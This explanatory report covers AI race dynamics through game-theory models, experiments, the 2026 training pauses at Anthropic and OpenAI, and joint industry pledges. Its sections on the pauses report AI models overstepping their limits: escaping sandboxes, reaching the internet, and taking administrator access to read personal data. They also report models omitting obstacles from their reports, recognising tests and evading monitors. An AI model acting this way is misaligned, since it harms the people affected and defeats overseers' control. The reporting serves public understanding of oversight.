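In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by cheating whatever its rival does, so both cheat and get 1 each, when complying would have given them 3 each. Trust makes no difference, because even a company certain of its rival's compliance does better by cheating. In the stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, a company wants to comply if it expects the other to. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability p, complying is worth 3p on average and cheating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Complying is therefore better whenever p is above one half.

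Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust (p in this example), a larger gain when both comply, a smaller loss for a company that complies alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats alone, and a worse result when both cheat. In the stag hunt, if a company that complies alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, a trust level of one third is enough. Fines and liability reduce the rewards for cheating. A fine of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma would turn the 5 into 2 and the 1 into −2, so a company would do better by complying whatever the other company did.

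Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI safety, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay, disputes the usual prisoner's dilemma model and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

That estimate can change the game. Suppose a company that cheats alone gets 5 if all goes well and 0 in a catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe above 40%, cheating is worth less than 3 on average, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A rival that puts the chance at 5% is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The first company would keep a pact if it trusted its rival to do the same, but the second would break it, so persuading the second company of the danger may matter more than building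 trust.

### When a pledge sustains itself

Companies interact repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. Suppose two companies agree to comply, and each will stop complying for good once it catches the other cheating. Let T be a company's payoff in a period when it cheats alone, R its payoff when both comply, and P its payoff when both cheat. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, and let q be the chance that the other company catches a cheat in any given period.

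A company that cheats once gains T − R immediately. If the other side catches it, it loses R − P in every later period. A loss of 1 in every later period is worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), today. The company therefore keeps its promise if

T − R ≤ q × (R − P) × d/(1 − d),

which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P)).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8, cheating gains 2 now and risks losing 2 × 4 = 8 later. The promise holds without a court or regulator if the chance of detection is at least 0.25 per period.

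The minimum detection chance depends on how much the companies value future payoffs. At d = 0.9 a chance of about 0.11 is enough, but at d = 0.5 detection must be certain, and below that even certain detection is not enough. A company that expects the race to be over in a year has a low d. Askell and colleagues make the related point that very fast progress could turn a repeated game into something closer to a single round. A bigger payoff for cheating also raises the minimum. If T rises from 5 to 8, the minimum q rises from 0.25 to 0.625.

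The payoffs in this calculation are invented for illustration, and it leaves out irreversible catastrophe. It assumes there is always a later period in which to punish cheating, but if the cheating causes a catastrophe, the punishment never comes. The punishment is also dangerous when catastrophe is possible, because it consists of both companies racing, and a company might be unwilling to carry it out. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, in which one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated and ends an agreement that both were keeping.

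Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the catastrophe explicitly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They begin from Amodei's September call for pacing and ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to the maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

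Firms that race ahead of safety increase their profits faster but risk a disaster that would end them. In the simplest version of the model, that risk is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. Suppose both firms' profits grow at 20% a year when both go at full speed, and safety advances half as fast as the firms could. If both firms pace themselves to stay level with safety, their profits grow at 10% a year without risk. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so pacing makes the firms better off only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least about 10% a year. A society that considered more than company profits would refuse far smaller risks. Any concern the firms have for wider losses, which the model leaves out, would make pacing easier.

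In the full model, firms race when the danger is low and pace when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, they may still race simply because each expects the other to.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm whose internal progress stays hidden until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but the players in their model run one race and make one choice, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together and speed up again if one stops cooperating, which requires them to see each other's progress. Developers deal with one another over years,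 so this second model seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them believes it is about to win outright.

### Experiments and simulation games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the most direct recent experiment. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

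A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. People who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

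The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign. The researchers chose the analyses behind all these patterns after seeing that their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

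The set-up also differs importantly from the AI race because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so players had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except as a threat to winning. The design favoured Unsafe from the start, since two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones. The imitation effect is still worth taking seriously because it fits the repeated-game models, in which one side's cheating ends the other's restraint.

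Simulation games offer less control but allow richer behaviour. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators in a structured way about what they had seen.

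In the games, the companies generally raced each other. Players running companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often took military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, for instance by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Deception was common even when the players had agreed to slow down, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most frequent events. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

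These are the recollections of people who ran the game, and one of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The game is better evidence about what happens once people believe they are in a race, but it cannot show that a race is inevitable, because its rules already assume something like one. Over the four years, the facilitators grew more worried that fears about AI could lead to a military conflict.

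### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that being first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues do not take this for granted. A later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. The race may also have no definite end. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and concludes that racing is in nobody's interest. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. But a company that believes the winner will take everything has the same reason to race whether or not it is right, so these doubts reduce the danger only if the competitors share them.

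The models also assume that compliance is easy to recognise. Real companies invest in safety to different degrees and may fall short without meaning to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether they have kept an agreement. A rival could have used the dispute over Anthropic's automated-research threshold as an excuse to abandon a pledge.

The models also simplify company motives. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, although they find this implausible. They add that the assumption can become self-fulfilling if companies come to expect the worst of one another.

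Perhaps the largest omission from the 2013 model is customers who will pay for safety. In the model, precautions can only lower a team's score. But a developer with a reputation for reliability might win more business and spend the income on research, so some of its precautions would raise its score. Hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors match the most careful company, depend on rewards of this kind. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers together make failures expensive.

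Those forces are weaker in AI. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and many failures would harm people who never bought it. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its clients' data, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. A developer that caused a pandemic could also never cover the damage.

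## What companies did when safety and speed conflicted

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily held back on at least five occasions, although developers in the race models find this hard to do while their competitors press on. Some of these decisions concerned pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict data. Others concerned reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results on tasks.

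| Decision | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | General sale of the model | February to June | Use by selected security defenders |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
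| OpenAI's September pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Customer products, which run in separate environments |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of that model | For good; a successor came nearly two months later | Sale of other models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Releases of finished models |

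### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 240-page system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for a model it had chosen not to release (Cuofano, 2026, *Anthropic Just Redefined the AI Frontier*). The company gave early access to people who defend computer systems while it finished its safety measures, according to *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated news summary. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber ability, so the company seems to have held the model back at its own discretion.

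Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to the blog techtrenches.dev. Caution probably accounts for less than four months of delay, because any release needs some time for testing. The same blog reports that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

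In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Marcus thinks the alarm was overblown. He points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after it called the model too dangerous to release, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold it to anyone who would pay. But a temporary restriction should end once the safeguards are ready, so the later sale is consistent with either a real danger or an exaggerated one. Determining which it was would require knowing what the defenders repaired before the sale and what the new guardrails blocked.

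OpenAI made a similar announcement in 2019, when it held back its model GPT-2 as too dangerous. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, and the computer scientist Bau (2026) recalls that holding it back felt like theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Anthropic did have something at stake with Mythos, if Amodei is right about the lost lead.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's August pause grew out of the Hugging Face incident. On 20 July the company shut down the container service it used for training, which ran programs in isolated packages, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which to resume. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest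 models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's later *Path to Astra*. In a separate post, OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company that was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November. The lost training time probably mattered more, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate its cost.

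The pause came with a stricter monitoring rule. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model in training used a gap in the network filters to consult an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow, while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours after that. An automatic shutdown had failed to trigger, which confused the staff. If the alert was highest priority, the response took about two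 hours longer than the August rule allowed. The intrusion was minor, and the model never identified the person.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no internet route they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise also exposed a flaw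 in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough to resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

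Anthropic also suspended some of its cybersecurity tests over the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error in cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and four models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data.

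Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI's two pauses support his point, because both came after agents had escaped and the company decided how long they would last as it went along.

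### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The July agents had also failed to stay within scope. OpenAI's capability thresholds do not cover such faults because they concern what a model can do, not whether it stays within its task.

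On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, neither new model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions, and it acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them,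 before extending internal use of Astra.

It is less clear that OpenAI fixed the reporting problem. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Both also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, and OpenAI then adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the model OpenAI withheld, so the new model may still improve on the withheld one. But OpenAI cited poor reporting as a reason to withhold one model in September, then released another with a known reporting problem in November. It has published no standard for how much poor reporting is acceptable, so outsiders can't tell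 whether the model improved or the company became more tolerant of the problem.

OpenAI's competitors moved ahead in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on an overall index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On release, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on that index, behind Fable's 65 and ahead of Carbon's 60. OpenAI had lost ground for several weeks but was competitive again within two months. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also announced a 20% price cut.

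### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

Amodei announced the pretraining delay in his essay of 30 November, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect its model weights and improve its alignment. Amodei writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. This distinguishes the delay from OpenAI's pauses. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

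Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. NDTV's report on the prospectus gives the reason as protecting model weights and intellectual property from theft, and does not mention alignment. Even a company with no interest in safety would want to protect its intellectual property, so part of the motive may have been commercial.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would set the company back much less. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety,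 which is a sacrifice regardless of the training schedule.

Anthropic kept releasing finished models, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it is holding back general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. Any loss of revenue from the pretraining delay will therefore come later. It could be large, because more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Investors seemed untroubled. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November* reports that existing investors had argued in September that a slower rollout would not hurt near-term earnings. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though techtrenches.dev notes that index funds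 had to buy them that day anyway.

### Where competition loosened the rules

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready in time. It now promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if every competitor with a comparable model is already more careful. Like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic argued that stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

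The reason is serious, but the change removed the part of the promise that was easiest to apply. Anthropic knows whether its own safeguards are ready, but often doesn't know how far its competitors have got. The new rule also doesn't explain why the company delayed pretraining in November. If American developers are usually only months apart, Anthropic can hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close, and nothing suggests that all its competitors had overtaken it on safety. So the policy apparently did not require the delay. That counts in the company's favour, but it also means that readers of the policy could not have predicted the delay and cannot rely on another.

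Anthropic had previously dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, a stricter level of protection, by the time any of its models required ASL-3, the level below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised were still missing. The company had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up PDF linked from its list of policy versions. Competition may not have been why Anthropic dropped this promise.

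OpenAI's safety framework has had a clause about competitors since April 2025. The previous version barred OpenAI from releasing any model above "medium" risk. The revised version no longer ruled out releasing even a critical-risk model if a competing lab was already releasing a similar one, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. The argument for such a clause is that once a dangerous ability is on sale, a second seller adds less danger than the first did. But a second seller can still bring in more users and lower prices. The clause also makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on the least careful company able to build a comparable model. When OpenAI released two models at the Critical level in November, it justified the decision by the strength of its safeguards, not by a competitor's release.

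Competitive pressure can also affect a launch even when the written rules don't change. On 19 September, a week after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later. A company can ask everyone to slow down and refuse to slow down alone without contradicting itself, but its competitors still have to respond to the new model.

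### What Google, Meta and xAI did

Google kept releasing models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out between OpenAI's September and November models and launched at a lower price per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra. Customers who want the best model for their money can go to a company that has not paused. But nothing suggests that Google released Carbon unsafely, and a company with its safeguards in place would have had no reason to wait.

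Asianet Newsable notes that Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported precautions like those Amodei had called for. Public support alone does not require xAI to give up a training run or a release. In October, Meta and Google were both looking for new funds to expand their data centres, which suggests that they expected to keep building larger models. Mowshowitz has found useful and sometimes embarrassing admissions in the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally in Google's. He worries that xAI or Meta could satisfy a reporting requirement without revealing much, and adds that the other three could do the same if they chose.

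### The "Race to the Top"

Anthropic has to explain why it builds a technology it fears. Amodei answers with what he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that when a careful developer publishes its safety techniques, other companies adopt them. Its good practices also attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. He denies that the strategy means building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

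Recruitment is his main example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

There is some outside evidence that safety standards spread between companies. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and other leading developers followed with their own. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But weaker standards can spread too. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework to allow it to take a competitor's behaviour into account, and ten months later Anthropic made its own promise to pause depend on competitors. Anthropic may not have been imitating OpenAI, but both companies faced the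 same pressure.

Amodei admits that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the tradeoff with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stays out, the chance is 60%. If it takes part and has a 50% chance of coming first, the chance of things going well is 70%. Taking part therefore gains 10 percentage points, and a little more if Anthropic's example makes its competitors safer. But if the added competition makes every company rush, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 points whoever comes first, the gain disappears. Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei, who is best placed to estimate them for Anthropic, also runs the company.

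Mowshowitz objects that the argument assumes the "top" is high enough. If Anthropic's standard falls well short of what powerful AI requires, matching it will not keep anyone safe, and the world will have sped up the technology for little in return. He also points out that Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place, though Amodei thinks the example is less powerful from there. This weakens the case for Anthropic to be first but leaves a case for it to stay near the front.

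The prospectus shows how strongly Anthropic's commercial interests favor speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. According to Yeni Şafak, the company also warns that competitors without similar safety measures may improve their models faster. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from using embedded evaluators, Anthropic will limit its pace only if the rest of the industry does too. The short pretraining delay is an exception.

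### Whether the pauses happened as described

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, as techtrenches.dev points out, and outsiders won't see when it begins. The company is the only source for the plan and the delay, and it decides when the work is finished. The same is true of OpenAI's pauses. About three weeks passed before outsiders learned that the September pause had ended.

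Complete fabrication is unlikely because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, which is why even techtrenches.dev believes that Anthropic moved something. Two commenters on StanislavKrym's post offer less secure arguments. One expects that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause, and the other thinks Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for such a small gain. Both arguments make complete fabrication hard to believe, but they are much weaker against exaggeration, such as calling a gap a sacrifice when part of it was already scheduled.

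Outsiders can check releases more easily than training. Anyone could see that Mythos was not on general sale in April and that GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but outsiders have only the companies' word for the reasons. A company might hold back a model because it is dangerous, because it performs worse than hoped, or because the company lacks the chips to serve it cheaply, and more than one of these can be true.

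A company's records can also mislead the company itself. The flaw that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors the company relied on to decide whether its systems were under control. The public record includes the pauses that companies chose or had to disclose, but not the times they saw a warning and carried on, so the cases of 2026 are poor evidence of how often developers stop when they should. They are good evidence that a developer can stop for days or weeks and remain competitive, but none of them tested whether a company would permanently give up its position.

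### The charge of self-interest

Techtrenches.dev complains that Anthropic described the pretraining delay to investors as a risk in October, then presented it to everyone else as leadership on safety once the shares were trading. The two versions are consistent, and Anthropic did not hide the delay, since the prospectus was public and the press covered it at once. A company must also disclose what could hurt its business before it sells shares. The complaint does show that Anthropic changed its emphasis depending on the audience. The prospectus is probably the safer guide to how much the delay hurt the business.

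Critics also see a pattern in the timing. In June, three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing, a co-founder published a warning about AI that builds itself. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the short interval led observers to connect the company's safety message with its valuation. Techtrenches.dev lists several more such coincidences but concedes it cannot prove anyone planned them. Anthropic released models so often in 2026, and spent so much of the year preparing its listing, that almost any announcement would have fallen near one or the other. The warnings also did not reliably raise the company's value. Yeni Şafak puts it at $2 trillion in mid-August and roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, a period that included Amodei's call for a slowdown, though slower growth may explain much of the fall.

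The more substantial worry is that established companies gain from the rules they ask for. Techtrenches.dev argues that a company that has just held an $81 billion share offering can afford government tests and compulsory waiting periods much more easily than a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, argues more generally that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour incumbents. He advises lawmakers to treat Amodei's views with some scepticism because of his stake in the outcome.

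Amodei replies that the laws he supports exempt small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, apply certain duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that this frees them from extra burdens. The exemption also does little to help a well-funded challenger that has crossed the revenue limit but is still far behind the leaders. But such a company might build a model as dangerous as the leaders' models, so exempting it too would defeat the purpose of the rules.

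This objection applies to calls for common rules but hardly to a company that pauses alone. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it imposed no costs on smaller developers and gave its largest competitors several weeks to compete against an older OpenAI model.

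## Joint company pledges and proposals for a common limit

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back on their own in 2026. In a joint pledge, several companies promise similar precautions at the same time. A government or another party outside the industry usually brings the companies together to agree on a text. Because any company can refuse to sign if it dislikes a clause, the wording tends towards what the most reluctant participant will accept. Each company is then responsible only for its own conduct, and the others normally cannot enforce its promise.

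### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep its models within them and what it would do if a model crossed one. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Other commitments covered responsibilities inside the company, public reporting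 and the role of outsiders. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The commitments' only deadline required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some companies missed it and faced no formal penalty. The commitments also let each company choose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise while tolerating very different risks.

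Senator Bernie Sanders tried to hold three companies to promises of this kind in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces in full his letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Sanders quoted Meta's 2025 statement that it would stop development if a model posed a critical risk that the company could not mitigate, along with similar statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, and told the companies to keep their promises. Anthropic had already dropped the promise he quoted. OpenAI tightened its controls and then released Astra. As with the companies' own frameworks, each company judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate.

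### The White House accord

The first clause of the one-page accord of 29 September commits each company to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in.

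The other three clauses add checks on those controls. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that any faults are repaired. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether this is happening. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, IANS reports.

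Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord has no capability thresholds and no condition under which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with them on what to examine. The reports go to the company's own board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), saw it as a move towards lighter regulation at a time when more people were calling for stricter rules.

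The original text had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and the White House announced several, which CNA (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It also "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

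These dates make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A board committee that meets early in January could be reviewing compliance with standards that do not exist yet.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then led confidential talks on the text and published it on 4 December, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch.

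The ten principles are much broader than the accord. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, they say AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always control it, because the "stakes are ultimate". They also cover the environment, fulfilling work, education and a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens. They require developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

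The drafters wanted to set out values and limits against which people could judge later choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and added that engineers now had to put them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Until someone does this, it will be hard to show that a company has broken one of the principles.

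| | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 signatories at first, later 20, from several regions including China | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the launch |
| Main duties | Set thresholds for severe risk, keep models within them and publish a safety framework | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Keep AI safe, honest and under human control, and make it serve people and the environment |
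| When to stop | When safeguards cannot keep the risk within the company's own threshold | No condition | A general duty of prudence at the frontier |
| Deadlines | February 2025 for the safety framework | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| If a company breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation | Damage to its reputation and its relations with the White House | Damage to its reputation |

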